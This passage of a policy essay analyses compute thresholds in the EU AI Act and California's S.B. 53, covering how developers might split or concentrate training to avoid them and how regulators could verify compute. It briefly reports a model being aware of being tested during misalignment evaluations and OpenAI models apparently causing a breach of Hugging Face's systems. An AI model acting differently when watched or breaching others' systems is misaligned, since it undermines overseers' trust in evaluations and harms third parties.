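| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | A factor of about 100 |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 |

On most tasks, though not mathematics and coding, the gains level off beyond the amounts in the first row. The estimates come from a 2023 Epoch AI study, which predates models trained specifically to reason at length, so current rates could be quite different.

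Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and Britain's emerging rules, and finds all three silent on inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10^15 for inference instead of the usual 10^11. They treat this as a thousandfold increase in inference, equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training, which gives a total of 10^26. But going from 10^11 to 10^15 is a ten-thousandfold increase, so the example doesn't match their own conversion rate.

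They also point out that heavy inference may not pay. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26, saving 9.9 × 10^25. The smaller model normally uses about 10^11 operations per token, or 10^14 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it needs a thousand times as much to match the larger model, each answer takes 10^17. The larger model would have used about 10^15, so the developer loses 9.9 × 10^16 on every answer:

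9.9 × 10^25 ÷ (9.9 × 10^16) = 10^9 answers.

The saving is gone after a billion answers. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number within days, so this is a poor way for a large company to avoid a threshold. But a government or criminal group that wanted a few thousand very good answers would never reach it.

### Whether models bunch below the thresholds

If developers respond to compute thresholds as French firms do to the 50-employee threshold, AI models should bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

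The compute estimates in Epoch AI's public database are too imprecise to show reliably whether a model near the threshold of 10^26 operations is above or below it. Even the estimates labeled "confident" have a 90 percent range that extends a factor of three in each direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has a 44 percent chance of an estimate above 10^26, and a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 has a 56 percent chance.

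Many estimates are much less certain than that, because companies don't publish model sizes or token counts. The errors can also run in the same direction. If outsiders overestimate most models from one company, as Kaplan believes they did with Claude, a real cluster below 10^26 would appear in the database as a spread of models above it. There are also so few models that a few extra on one side of a threshold could easily be chance. Using Epoch AI's data, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26.

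So neither a flat curve nor a bump in this database would show whether developers respond to the thresholds. A useful test would need exact compute totals from the companies, calculated under one counting rule.

### Telling avoidance from efficiency

With accurate records, an investigator could look for several differences.

| Evidence | If the developer is being efficient | If it is avoiding a threshold |
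|---|---|---|
| Distance below the threshold | Totals vary widely | Totals are often just below it |
| Timing | Compute falls as methods improve | Compute falls when a law passes or takes effect |
| Cost | The method is the cheapest way to get the same ability | The developer pays more or accepts a weaker model |
| A change in the threshold | Totals hardly respond | Totals move with it |

The evidence on Anthropic mostly fits the middle column. Models that used far less than 10^26 left unused a lot of compute that a company avoiding the threshold would have wanted to use. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has also asked lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. Anthropic has postponed its next large pre-training run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that the run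 will use about 1.5 × 10^27.

Cost is probably the most useful sign of avoidance, because avoiding a threshold usually means doing something that would otherwise make no commercial sense. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence of packing, because a company that already has a large model saves money by using it to teach smaller ones. A large model trained to teach a single smaller one, and never used for anything else, would be harder to explain commercially.

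A different measure could make avoidance easier. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing how they end pre-training, because customers don't pay for low loss. On the published figures, a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

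Kaplan also argues that such a limit would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, its four latest models scored, from smallest to largest, 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested. A threshold on total compute gives companies less reason to make this switch, since it counts pretraining and reinforcement learning equally.

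### Forecasts and actual counts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected in 2025 that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Reaching that number from about 20 at the end of 2024 requires growth of about 70 percent a year. At a constant growth rate, there would be 34 models by the end of 2025 and 57 by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models by June 2025, slightly ahead of this path. That count also exceeded the lowest forecast by Erben and colleagues for the following year. Their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007. The highest looks far too large for models at the scale of the leading laboratories, though nobody knows how many private models and modified versions exist.

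The projection of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 is harder to assess. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above that threshold. Since then, the count has depended on estimates for companies that don't disclose their compute, and Anthropic's statement suggests that some of its models in the count may be below the threshold. If other companies also get more from smaller runs, fewer models will pass 10^26 than projected, even if the industry's total compute grows as expected.

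### Following the rules below the threshold

Large developers do some of what the laws require, regardless of a model's compute. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, as well as on the largest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators at Anthropic will verify safety practices and report incidents, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes publishing how the company divides its compute.

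Companies have practical reasons to treat all models alike. A company selling in Europe has to evaluate models above 10^25 anyway, and a model that it keeps training may later pass 10^26. Running one safety process is also simpler than deciding for each model whether the law requires it. These reasons are weaker for a small developer with one model far below both thresholds, and companies can change voluntary practices at any time.

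The legal duty still matters when incidents occur. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were behind a breach of Hugging Face's systems. California's duty to report serious incidents applies to frontier models, so whether it covers a case like this depends partly on compute figures that OpenAI doesn't normally publish.

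California may soon rely less on the threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature applied those standards to every developer, keeping a model below the 10^26 threshold would no longer exempt it from safety testing.

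## Checking whether separate workloads are one training run

A developer that splits one model's training into several runs could report each run accurately and still conceal that they belong together. A regulator therefore has to check both whether the developer's declarations are true and whether they leave out any large use of computing, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats as separate problems. The developer's own documents help with the first check, but the second requires evidence from someone else, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips, a data-centre operator or an employee.

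### Who can see the work

Cloud companies could use their billing and usage records to estimate each customer's compute, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes. A company would add up all the customer's jobs, check the result against the chip-hours it billed, and report the total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors.

This total is only an upper limit on the customer's training on this company's chips, because it also includes other work, such as answering users' questions. It leaves out anything the customer did on another company's chips.

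Data-centre operators could narrow the range by keeping a register of how their chips are used, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute accounting. The operator tries to show that other work left too few chip-hours for a large training run. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the register shows 5 million chip-hours of other work, the remaining 2.2 million could supply only about 3.2 × 10^24 operations.

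Four such data centres together, however, would have enough unexplained hours for about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so someone has to combine their registers. Someone also has to test whether the entries are true, and one proposal is to rerun part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust.

Regulators could also map the large clusters, using company announcements, records of chip sales and satellite images. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced its purchase of 350,000 H100 chips. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Such a map would show who could train a very large model, but not whether they had done so.

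### Adding up a customer's workloads

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could probably detect divided training, mostly with data they already collect. The name "compute structuring" comes from the banking offence of splitting cash transactions. Their case depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the training of a frontier model.
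- These companies can record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each workload without seeing the customer's code or data.
- They can identify their customers.
- They report large workloads to one another or to a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Most large runs take about 100 days.

The method first screens each workload for signs of training, such as a large number of operations or very fast connections between machines. It then adds up the compute used by a customer's suspicious workloads if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, an inspector examines the workloads more closely.

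Suppose a customer runs three workloads, and the threshold is 10^26 operations.

| Workload | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| April to June | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| July to September | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

No single workload passes the threshold, but their combined total passes it during the third. If the customer had used a different cloud company each time, none of the three companies would have seen more than 4 × 10^25, so the method needs shared reports and reliable identification.

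Seferis and Fist would also flag customers whose combined workloads run fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. They accept that a slower developer might escape, but argue that its model would be out of date by the time it was finished. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain they cite, a given ability takes about 27 times less compute after three years, so the leading models would be far ahead. The delay helps less if the regulator is worried about a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, since an outdated model could still have it.

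### How far the assumptions hold

The case for this method rests on assumptions. Seferis and Fist did not test it on real workloads, and they note that the datasets cloud companies have published don't represent frontier training. Nobody knows how many divided runs the method would catch or how many innocent customers it would flag.

They are willing to accept false alarms because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But they suggest screening workloads of about 10^24 operations or more when the legal threshold is 10^26, because small workloads can add up. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, which many ordinary customers could afford. A company that serves a popular chatbot might also pass the total through inference alone.

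Cloud records can't settle whether a customer's workloads belong to one training run. The method adds up a customer's workloads, whereas the laws count the compute used for each model. A company that trains two unrelated models with 6 × 10^25 operations each has used 1.2 × 10^26 in all, but neither is a frontier model under California's law. To tell this case from a divided run, an inspector would have to know whether the company used the weights from one run in the other, or later combined the weights of both.

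Seferis and Fist acknowledge that new training methods could make related workloads harder to connect. They recommend regularly reviewing the method used to connect them and, if necessary, adding checks built into the chips. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training across distant sites could let developers evade compute rules unless regulators adopt countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblower protections.

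New providers also somewhat weaken the assumption about the number of cloud companies. Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing deal with Nscale, a young British company, in August 2026 and was later in talks for another of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. Seferis and Fist say the exact number doesn't matter, but every newcomer would have to join the reporting scheme.

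Developers that own their data centres leave a larger gap. When Google or Meta trains a model on its own chips, no separate cloud company has a record of the work. The regulator has to rely on the developer's logs, or on cruder outside evidence such as electricity use.

### Identifying customers

Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses and payment details. A fuller check, modelled on the "know your customer" rules for banks, would also establish who ultimately owns the customer and what it wants the computing power for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as straightforward for a single cloud company and difficult across several, particularly when they are in different countries.

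American rules have moved in this direction mainly to keep computing power from foreign adversaries. Executive Order 14110 told cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers run programmes to identify their customers (*Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). In January 2026 the department made customer checks a condition of some licences to export chips to China (Federal Register, 2026).

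An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by adding up computing power across sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or owned by companies based there. The limit for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, these would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

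The limit applies to "linked data centers" as a group if they share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, wants to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Since 2009 it had held that providing such power was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

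The rule measures available computing power, not the operations used to train a model, so it can't be used to enforce a training threshold. But it gives data-centre operators a reason to find out who owns their customers and to add up capacity across sites, and Seferis and Fist's method also requires both steps.

### Comparing the developer's own figures

A simpler check is to compare the two compute estimates that Erben and colleagues want from every developer, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. The estimates normally differ by a factor of only about 1.4, so the researchers suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. This test is loose, since a tenfold difference is far larger than the Commission's 30 percent reporting margin and as large as the difference between the EU and American thresholds.

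Electricity use provides a third estimate. If each H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, training with 10^25 operations would use about 10 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported 8 × 10^24 operations and 30 gigawatt-hours would need to explain the discrepancy, because that much electricity could have powered about 3 × 10^25 operations.

All three estimates depend largely on information from the developer, so a dishonest developer could make them agree. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing the estimates can't detect fraud. The comparison is even weaker against splitting, because the estimates for one run can match while the developer leaves out another run that belongs to the same model. The check could expose the omission only if it started from all the developer's chip-hours, as compute accounting does.

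Larger training runs generally lead to better test scores, so a regulator can estimate a model's training compute from its scores without relying on the developer. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. They also think spot checks would be useful for models that developers report as clearly below the threshold.

This check would produce many false alarms at present, because a model trained with better methods looks the same as one whose developer understated its compute. It would also flag a model trained on a larger model's outputs, even if the developer had followed the EU's counting rules. A high score is a reason to ask for records, but it doesn't prove that the declared compute is wrong.

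### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's powers are strongest against the developer itself. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a model's provider for documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. It can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, it can then evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a graduated series.

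Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access for an evaluation that includes the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The weights would help to check the design-based estimate because they reveal the number of parameters, but the Commission would still need training records to find out how many tokens the developer trained on.

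Article 91 does not mention cloud companies, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act lets the Commission obtain data from these companies or make them identify customers. The Commission could instead ask a model provider for its cloud bills. Bills would be harder to falsify than an estimate because the cloud company has its own copies, but the Commission can ask only providers it knows about.

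| Check | Can the Commission use it now? |
|---|---|
| Comparing the developer's estimates | Yes |
| Looking for models that perform too well | Yes, as a reason to ask questions |
| Getting usage records from cloud companies | No clear power; cloud companies could cooperate voluntarily |
| Making cloud companies identify large customers | Probably needs new legislation |
| Mapping large clusters | Yes, from public information; compulsory reports probably need new legislation |
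| Receiving reports from whistleblowers | Yes |

New legislation would solve only part of the problem, because about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. The EU would also need to enforce its law abroad or reach agreements with other governments, above all the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance.

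Cloud companies may resist, because they promise their customers confidentiality. Some also develop models, so if reports were shared within the industry, they could learn how much compute their rivals are using. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with coded identifiers. The codes would offer little protection to frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and a rival could probably guess which one had run a workload of 5 × 10^25 operations. Sending the reports only to a regulator would be safer.

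### Employees and contractors

An engineer may know something that no billing record contains, such as whether the company planned from the start for several runs to be parts of one model. The EU's AI Office has a confidential tool for reporting such information. It is open to employees, contractors and suppliers of AI developers, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

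Since 2 August 2026, the EU's law against retaliation has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. AIWI says this protection applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law, which would exclude many engineers who train frontier models in the United States.

California's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated S.B. 53. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that this category leaves out many job roles. However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a legal violation, provided that California law governs the employment contract. The exclusions therefore matter less for reports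 of false compute figures than for general warnings about danger.

These protections are less certain when a developer has split its training in a way the law allows. An employee who reports the split may not be reporting a violation, and would have to rely on a reasonable belief that the separate runs should count as one.

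## Where the comparison with gerrymandering holds and where it fails

A voter who challenges a district map and an engineer who reports a divided training run both object to how someone has grouped voters or compute. A regulator can address the engineer's objection by adding up the compute used across the runs, if the law allows it, but adding up votes across districts doesn't help the voter, because each district still elects its own member.

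### Sums and seats

Suppose a developer divides a total of C operations into n parts, c1 to cn, and the law compares each part with a threshold T. If the parts are equal, none of them exceeds the threshold as long as

n ≥ C ÷ T.

With 2.5 × 10^26 operations and a threshold of 10^26, three parts of about 8.3 × 10^25 are enough. If the law compares the sum with the threshold instead, the number of parts makes no difference, because

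c1 + c2 + … + cn = C

for every way of dividing C. The total is 2.5 × 10^26 whether the developer uses three parts or three thousand.

When seats are won district by district, the result depends on how voters are divided. Proportional representation removes that dependence by giving each party seats in line with its total vote. It is the electoral counterpart of an aggregation rule, because both make the outcome depend on totals that regrouping can't change. The 50 voters in the earlier example would elect three Green members and two Orange ones wherever the district lines ran. The match isn't perfect, since an aggregation rule still gives a yes-or-no result, and many countries apply proportional representation region by region, so the placement of boundaries can still have some effect.

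Aggregation is much easier to adopt for training compute than for House districts. California did it in one paragraph of S.B. 53. Congress has required single-member House districts since 1967, and changing that would take the votes of members who won their seats under the present system.

Some rules for combining parts make the count depend on the number of parts again. If a regulator counts only the largest of n equal parts, as Erben and colleagues recommended for mixtures of experts, the count is C ÷ n and falls with every extra part. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing from the model developer Cohere, argues that summing the components of a mixture of experts could greatly overstate the risk, while counting each one alone could miss the risk of the whole. Both objections are reasonable, but only summing gives a count that a developer can't change by choosing the number of parts.

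A threshold can also apply to a data centre. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 post on the blog Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball considered rules that would make data centres identify customers with large training runs. If such a rule applied to each facility separately, a developer could train one model across several sites without triggering a check at any of them. Ball was unsure how far this could go, because the sites must keep exchanging changes to the weights and the speed of light limits how fast they can do it. S.B. 53 would still count the whole run, because it adds up all the compute used to train a model, wherever the training takes place.

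### Which operations belong to which model

The comparison holds in that counting doesn't settle the question in either case. In *Rucho*, the Supreme Court's difficulty was that vote totals don't establish how many seats a party deserves. Similarly, the number of operations a company performs doesn't establish which operations belong to which model. Voters are still easier to count than compute, because states publish their vote totals and companies usually keep their operation counts private.

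Each voter lives in one district, so the districts' totals add up to the state's, but an operation can contribute to several models or to none. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a base model, then another 2 × 10^25 on each of three products built from it, the pre-training operations contribute to all three products.

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
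| All the company's training | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Each product, including the whole base | 8 × 10^25 each | No |
| Each product, including a third of the base | 4 × 10^25 each | No |

Counting the whole base for every product makes the three totals add up to 2.4 × 10^26, twice what the company used. Dividing the base among the products gives the correct sum, but then the company could lower each one's total by releasing a fourth product.

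The same difficulty affects work that never touches the final model's weights. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, describe several kinds, including preparing data, training a teacher model, and training versions the developer later rejects. They would count everything a project uses, except free resources others have published and work done only to reduce risks to society. This draws the boundary around the project instead of the model, which makes it easier to recognise but still vague. They accept that basic research useful for many later models remains a grey area.

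Others would count much less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches of training, exclusions that Casper and colleagues call loopholes. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that re-measuring a model after each fine-tuning would be impractical. The argument that fine-tuning adds little has become weaker as post-training has grown.

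Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^24 operations and uses another 5 × 10^23 to generate private data with it. The developer then pre-trains a student model with 6 × 10^24 operations and post-trains it with 3 × 10^24.

| Who sets the rule | What counts for the student | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission | Pre-training, post-training and generating the data | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
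| Casper and colleagues | All of these, plus training the teacher | 1.45 × 10^25 | Yes |

Even the broadest rule can count the same training twice when models help to train one another. DeepSeek put the direct cost of developing its V3 model at less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that this leaves out R1, whose outputs helped to train V3. But DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's pre-trained base, so adding all of R1's training to V3's would count that pre-training twice.

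*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a harder case. A model above the threshold could discover a more efficient design, which its developer could then use to train a new model below the threshold. The first model's compute would have helped to produce the second, but human researchers and other models may have helped too. The second model might then discover a third design, and no measurement could determine how much each model or researcher contributed.

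Some of these questions have factual answers, such as whether a developer started from a particular set of weights. The rest need a convention, like the ones accountants use to divide a factory's rent among its products. A legislature can adopt such a convention without deciding what each model deserves, because models have no claim to a fair share of operations. It does have to decide what each group of voters deserves when it chooses a rule for dividing seats, since the rule determines how much power each group has. Attribution is therefore easier to settle by law, although Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could settle it differently, leaving a model covered in some states but not in others.

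### Who draws the line

A developer arranges compute around a threshold that someone else has fixed, whereas a mapmaker moves the lines themselves around voters who mostly stay where they are. The legislators and officials who choose the threshold and decide which operations count towards it are closer to the mapmaker.

The people who set a compute threshold can't aim as precisely as a mapmaker, who can move a boundary by one street, because the threshold applies to everyone. But there are so few developers that they can often predict who will end up on each side. According to Ball's post, the basic intention behind the threshold in Biden's order was to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the government about their plans. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, Hacker (2023) argued in a statement on the deal that its threshold of 10^25 was too high. Hacker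 knew of only one model that certainly exceeded it, GPT-4, and thought that Gemini and perhaps one or two others might.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the regulation of foundation model developers as one of the most heavily lobbied topics in the negotiations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, France and Germany argued against any rules on general-purpose AI because they feared that their own companies would be at a competitive disadvantage. The compromise was a two-tier system, and both models that Hacker named as candidates for the upper tier were American.

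Industry later tried to change both the number and the counting rules. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, made these requests while the Commission was preparing its guidelines:

| Request | Position since the guidelines of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 | Still 10^25 |
| Stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data | Providers count it unless the data is publicly accessible |
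| Stop adding the compute of a modification to that of the original model | A provider adds its own later training; an unrelated company normally becomes a provider only above one third of the original compute |

The last outcome gave industry part of what it wanted, but that doesn't prove lobbying produced it. The submission argued that a small company could become responsible for systemic risk by making a minor change to a model just below 10^25, and officials could have found that persuasive on its merits. The submission also warned that developers might skip small safety improvements to stay below the threshold. Casper and colleagues' exemption for work that only reduces risk would address that problem more narrowly than leaving out all modifications.

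Changes to the counting rules deserve at least as much scrutiny as changes to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations is easy to notice and affects every model in between. Excluding a teacher model's training compute from the student's total looks like a technical detail, and it helps only developers who use distillation. Such an exclusion is also more like redrawing a district boundary than raising the threshold is, because it changes which operations count toward which total.

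The EU can move its threshold more easily than California can. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Commission can amend the EU threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's S.B. 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026. *AI Act Simplification* (2025), from Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, asks for a reassessment every six months. Reviews that frequent would give every interested company two chances a year to lobby.

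Legislators have less at stake personally when they set a compute threshold than when they draw a district map, because a new map can protect their own seats by changing who votes in their districts. A higher threshold may please a local industry or a donor, but it doesn't change who those voters are.

### What it costs to divide

A voter still has one full vote after a mapmaker moves them to another district, but computing operations can lose much of their value when a developer splits one large run into several small ones, because the separate models learn many of the same things.

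How much a developer loses by splitting a training run depends on how closely the parts stay connected. Dividing one model's training into stages loses almost nothing, but a regulator can recognise the stages by their shared weights. Models trained entirely separately are harder to connect on paper, but they are also harder to combine into a good system, which works in the regulator's favour. Distillation is the main exception, because an existing teacher model can improve many student models with little compute.

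If splitting a training run makes the resulting model less capable, it also lowers the risk, much as Heim and Koessler argue that using less compute does. Suppose a developer splits 10^26 operations and ends up with a model no better than one trained on 2 × 10^25. The law has missed the full amount of compute, but the model is less dangerous than that amount would suggest. Gerrymandering has no such offsetting effect, since a party that wins a majority through a redrawn map has all the powers of a majority.

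Thin margins can hurt both mapmakers and developers, though for different reasons. Voters may change sides, while a developer just below a compute threshold may pass it with the next update. A court might also decide that some operations the developer excluded should have counted.

### Cash, railways and training runs

Structuring, the banking offence of dividing cash to avoid a report, resembles splitting a training run more closely than gerrymandering does. In both, someone divides a quantity they control to stay below a government threshold, and adding the parts together reveals the full amount. Splitting a railway into short sections to avoid an environmental assessment is closer still in one respect, because the sections, like the parts of a training run, are worth most once they are joined.

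| Question | Gerrymandering | Structuring cash | Splitting a railway | Dividing training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person dividing control? | The boundaries | The deposits | The definition of the project | The arrangement of the training |
| Who sets the cutoff? | Election law | The Treasury | The legislature | The legislature or the Commission |
| Does adding the parts settle the matter? | No | Yes | Yes, if they form one project | Yes, if the operations belong to one model |
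| Does dividing reduce the final value? | No | No | Not if the builder completes every section | Often |

Cash-reporting rules are a poor guide to enforcing compute thresholds, because a bank counts the deposits and has no stake in hiding them. The AI rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check them. S.B. 53 and the EU guidelines also contain no offence like structuring, which is splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting. Such an offence would be hard to prove because companies also have commercial reasons to train smaller models.

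For cracking, the older cases about cash and construction therefore give lawmakers better guidance than elections do. Gerrymandering does supply a second technique, packing, which has no obvious counterpart in banking because depositing $100,000 openly doesn't make several smaller deposits more valuable. But a mapmaker packs the other side's voters to waste their surplus votes, whereas a developer packs its own compute into a teacher model to use the results repeatedly.

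### Regulating the company instead

A law could avoid having to divide operations among models by applying to the developer as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the main rules for frontier AI on the size of a company's effort. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer this as an illustration and say a law could instead count only spending on compute.

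A company's spending is the total across everything it does. Splitting one large run into four small ones does not lower that total, and neither does training a teacher model for several student models. A company-wide total would also include the experiments and synthetic data that Kaplan says use so much of Anthropic's compute. The regulator would no longer have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Covered companies would report regularly on any major new capabilities they had found. They would also report before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not they called the result a new model.

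Ball and Ramakrishnan's other arguments concern risks that a threshold for each model can miss. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or overlook an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only together, for example if one can act skilfully on its own and a much weaker one has been trained on unpublished facts about biological weapons. Dozens of small models working together could pose as much danger as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and whose failures spread, rather than to drug companies, which regulators supervise one product at a time.

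The strength of the case depends on how well spending identifies the companies that matter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Governor Newsom's request, considers general thresholds based on a developer's size undesirable. Small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by number of employees. A general threshold could also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

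Ball and Ramakrishnan's test counts only spending on advanced AI, which resolves the last of these objections but doesn't fully resolve the first. Even if V3 cost DeepSeek a hundred times the reported figure of about $6 million, the total would be around $600 million, well below $1 billion. At Heim and Koessler's price, a company could spend the full $1 billion on about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, 14 times California's threshold for a single model. A lower limit would cover more developers but also burden more start-ups.

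Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this kind of gap as the more worrying objection. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, a rule for the largest companies won't be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI as models and systems whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best, which would include a cheap but excellent model. But as with other tests of capability, developers can't be certain before training whether a model will be covered, and the definition requires agreement on which benchmarks to use.

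A test based on spending also raises questions of attribution. A company might use the same chips for research in the morning and for customers in the afternoon. A company that designs its own chips may also pay less per operation than one that rents chips. Price differences wouldn't affect a test based on total compute, but someone would still have to separate research from ordinary use.

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the venture capital firm a16z prefers thresholds based on revenue to those based on training cost or compute. As an investor in start-ups, it has a stake in the choice. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a revenue threshold misses well-funded companies with few sales.

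Existing laws combine tests of the model with tests of the company. S.B. 53's fullest duties require both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and large revenue, so a company avoids them by staying below either threshold. If exceeding one threshold were enough, the company would have to stay below both. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, since a developer can lower one figure while raising the other by replacing expensive human data with machine-generated data, or the reverse.

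A developer can split its company as well as its training runs. One that spends $1.8 billion a year might create two subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with such manoeuvres. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one would be obvious.

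That answer is convincing for subsidiaries, where ownership records show the connection, but less so for companies with different owners. Casper and colleagues would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they couldn't pass a partly trained model from one to the next and restart the count. They would also let regulators count anything the same developer had published in, for example, the previous six months, so that it couldn't release a base model and then treat that model as a free public resource. Neither rule covers a series of independent companies that each improve the last one's published model, because they have no common owner and no agreement for a regulator to find.
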